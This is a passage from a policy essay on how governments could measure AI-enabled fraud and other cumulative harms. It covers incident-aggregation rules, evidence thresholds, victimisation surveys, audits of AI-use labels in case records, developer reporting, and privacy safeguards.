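In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues make this criticism of both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tried them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, but gradual harms were harder to assess. For example, users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and this counted as a severe harm under the criteria only because related incidents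 could be assessed together.

The EU already has such a rule for finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks must combine computer incidents that share a root cause before judging how serious they are. In the jailbreak example, a similar rule would treat the 25,000 frauds as one incident. But someone would first have to discover the shared cause, and each bank would see only the frauds against its own customers.

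"AI was involved" would be too broad a root cause for combining cases into one incident, because that incident would never end. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance for such continuing harms, as banks do for fraud losses, and raising an alarm only when the rate changes abnormally. If a country expected 400 voice-cloning frauds a month, chance alone would move the count by about 20, so officials might investigate after two consecutive months above 460.

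The critics are right about the gap, but there are reasons for the single-incident rule. California's legislators wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophes, and an AI developer usually can't see what a fraud victim lost. If developers had to report every suspected fraud, the emergency office would receive thousands of minor reports and might overlook a serious one. It would be better to keep the rule for catastrophes and measure cumulative harm separately.

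Waiting for harm can also be a mistake when a single event could be disastrous. Gomez and colleagues would require an immediate report if a model helped someone with a biological weapon, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require countries to report even one case of smallpox.

### How much evidence to wait for

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, says that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they act too late.

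People who want to wait for well-attributed cases can point out that fraud rose quickly before chatbots existed. A government that blamed AI for the whole increase might restrict tools that banks use to stop fraud, and neglect stolen passwords or weak payment checks. People who want to act on totals can reply that many uses of AI leave no trace, and that a thorough investigation can take years. By the time enough cases are confirmed, offenders may have moved on to a newer model.

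Neither side has to be certain before acting. Suppose officials estimate a 20% chance that AI will add $10 billion to yearly losses, and a rule would prevent half of that increase. The rule's expected benefit is $1 billion a year (20% × $10 billion × 50%), so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that each year. A cheap rule that a government can easily reverse therefore needs much weaker evidence than a ban on releasing a model. This is a good argument for starting with reporting requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

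Interested parties can exploit either measure. Lukosiute and colleagues note that security companies gain publicity from large damage estimates. The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* reports failing to trace the calculation behind one popular figure, and raises the concern that regulators might ban new language models because of such projections. AI-attributed cases can also be exploited. A security company can use one frightening deepfake case to sell a product, and a bank with poor checks can blame a loss on sophisticated AI.

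AI companies can cite a flat total harm rate or a short list of confirmed cases as evidence that their models are safe. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. Whoever produces the official figures should therefore have no stake in the result, and should publish the method before the figures.

### A combined system

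A better system would measure total harm and AI use separately, then compare them. A large victimisation survey, repeated every year with the same questions, would measure total harm. In the 2020 American survey, 1.08% of adults were victims of bank and card fraud. For a crime that common, researchers would need to survey about 40,000 adults each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in victims from one year to the next. To detect a 2% rise, they would need to survey about 3.7 million.

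The second part would be a standard field for AI use in police, bank and incident response records. Gomez and colleagues' criteria attach a confidence level to the judgement that AI was a cause, and a case report could do the same for AI use:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A message in the offender's chat history matches one the victim received |
| Probable | Analysts find traces of speech synthesis in a recorded call |
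| Possible | The victim thought the voice was cloned, but nobody recorded it |
| No sign found | Investigators looked for AI use and found none |
| Not checked | Nobody looked |

The last two levels prevent the common mistake of treating a blank field as a case without AI. Investigators should also record whether the offender could have committed the crime without AI.

Most officers will have little time to look for AI, so the third part would be an audit. Suppose police label 2,000 of 100,000 frauds as involving AI. A specialist team then examines 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases, chosen at random. It finds AI in 80% of the labelled cases and 10% of the others. The estimated number of frauds involving AI is:

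2,000 × 80% + 98,000 × 10% = 11,400

Allowing for chance, the number would be between about 8,800 and 14,000. Even specialists will miss some AI use, but repeating the audit would help distinguish a rise in AI use from better labelling. If police labelled 4,000 cases the next year and the audit again found about 11,400, the rise in labelled cases would probably be due to officers getting better at recognising AI.

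For the fourth part, AI developers would confidentially report how many accounts they banned for each kind of misuse, how many active users they had, and any changes to their detection methods. They would first need common definitions. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm, for which OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on overlapping but different categories.

Analysts could then compare the survey with the audit:

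| Total fraud | Share involving AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | AI is replacing older tools, or better defences are offsetting its effect |
| Rising | Steady | Other causes are more likely, unless AI has become more effective |
| Rising | Rising | AI may be a cause, so compare with crimes that it helps less |

Officials could also decide in advance how to respond to each trend. Mengesha and colleagues recommend urgent investigation, and possibly regulation, when both exposure and harm per exposure are growing. If exposure is falling but harm per exposure is growing, they recommend targeted protection instead.

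### Costs and privacy

The costs would be modest compared with the losses. At $50 an interview, the survey of 40,000 adults would cost $2 million a year. A survey large enough to detect a 2% rise would cost about $185 million. An audit of 1,000 cases at ten hours each would keep about six investigators busy full time. If the AI field added one minute to each of a million complaints, it would take up roughly another ten full-time jobs. A larger risk than the expense is that busy officers might tick "not checked" every time, and then the audit would have to provide nearly all the information.

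Privacy is the more serious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a government database of suspicious conversations would include many innocent users. Developers should therefore send the government only counts and keep the conversations, with independent auditors checking a sample on company premises. The law could bar police from using the statistics to search for suspects and require the samples to be deleted by a set date.

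Matching accounts across companies to avoid counting the same offender twice would be harder to do safely. Companies could replace each phone number with a scrambled code, but there are few enough phone numbers that someone who knew the scrambling method could try them all and work out which number matched each code. A third party could hold a secret key for the matching and delete the codes afterwards, but people would have to trust it.

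If victims expect the audit to involve searching their phones over a $200 fraud, fewer will report one, and the complaint figures will become less complete. Investigators should ask for consent, even though some victims will refuse and the sample will be less representative.
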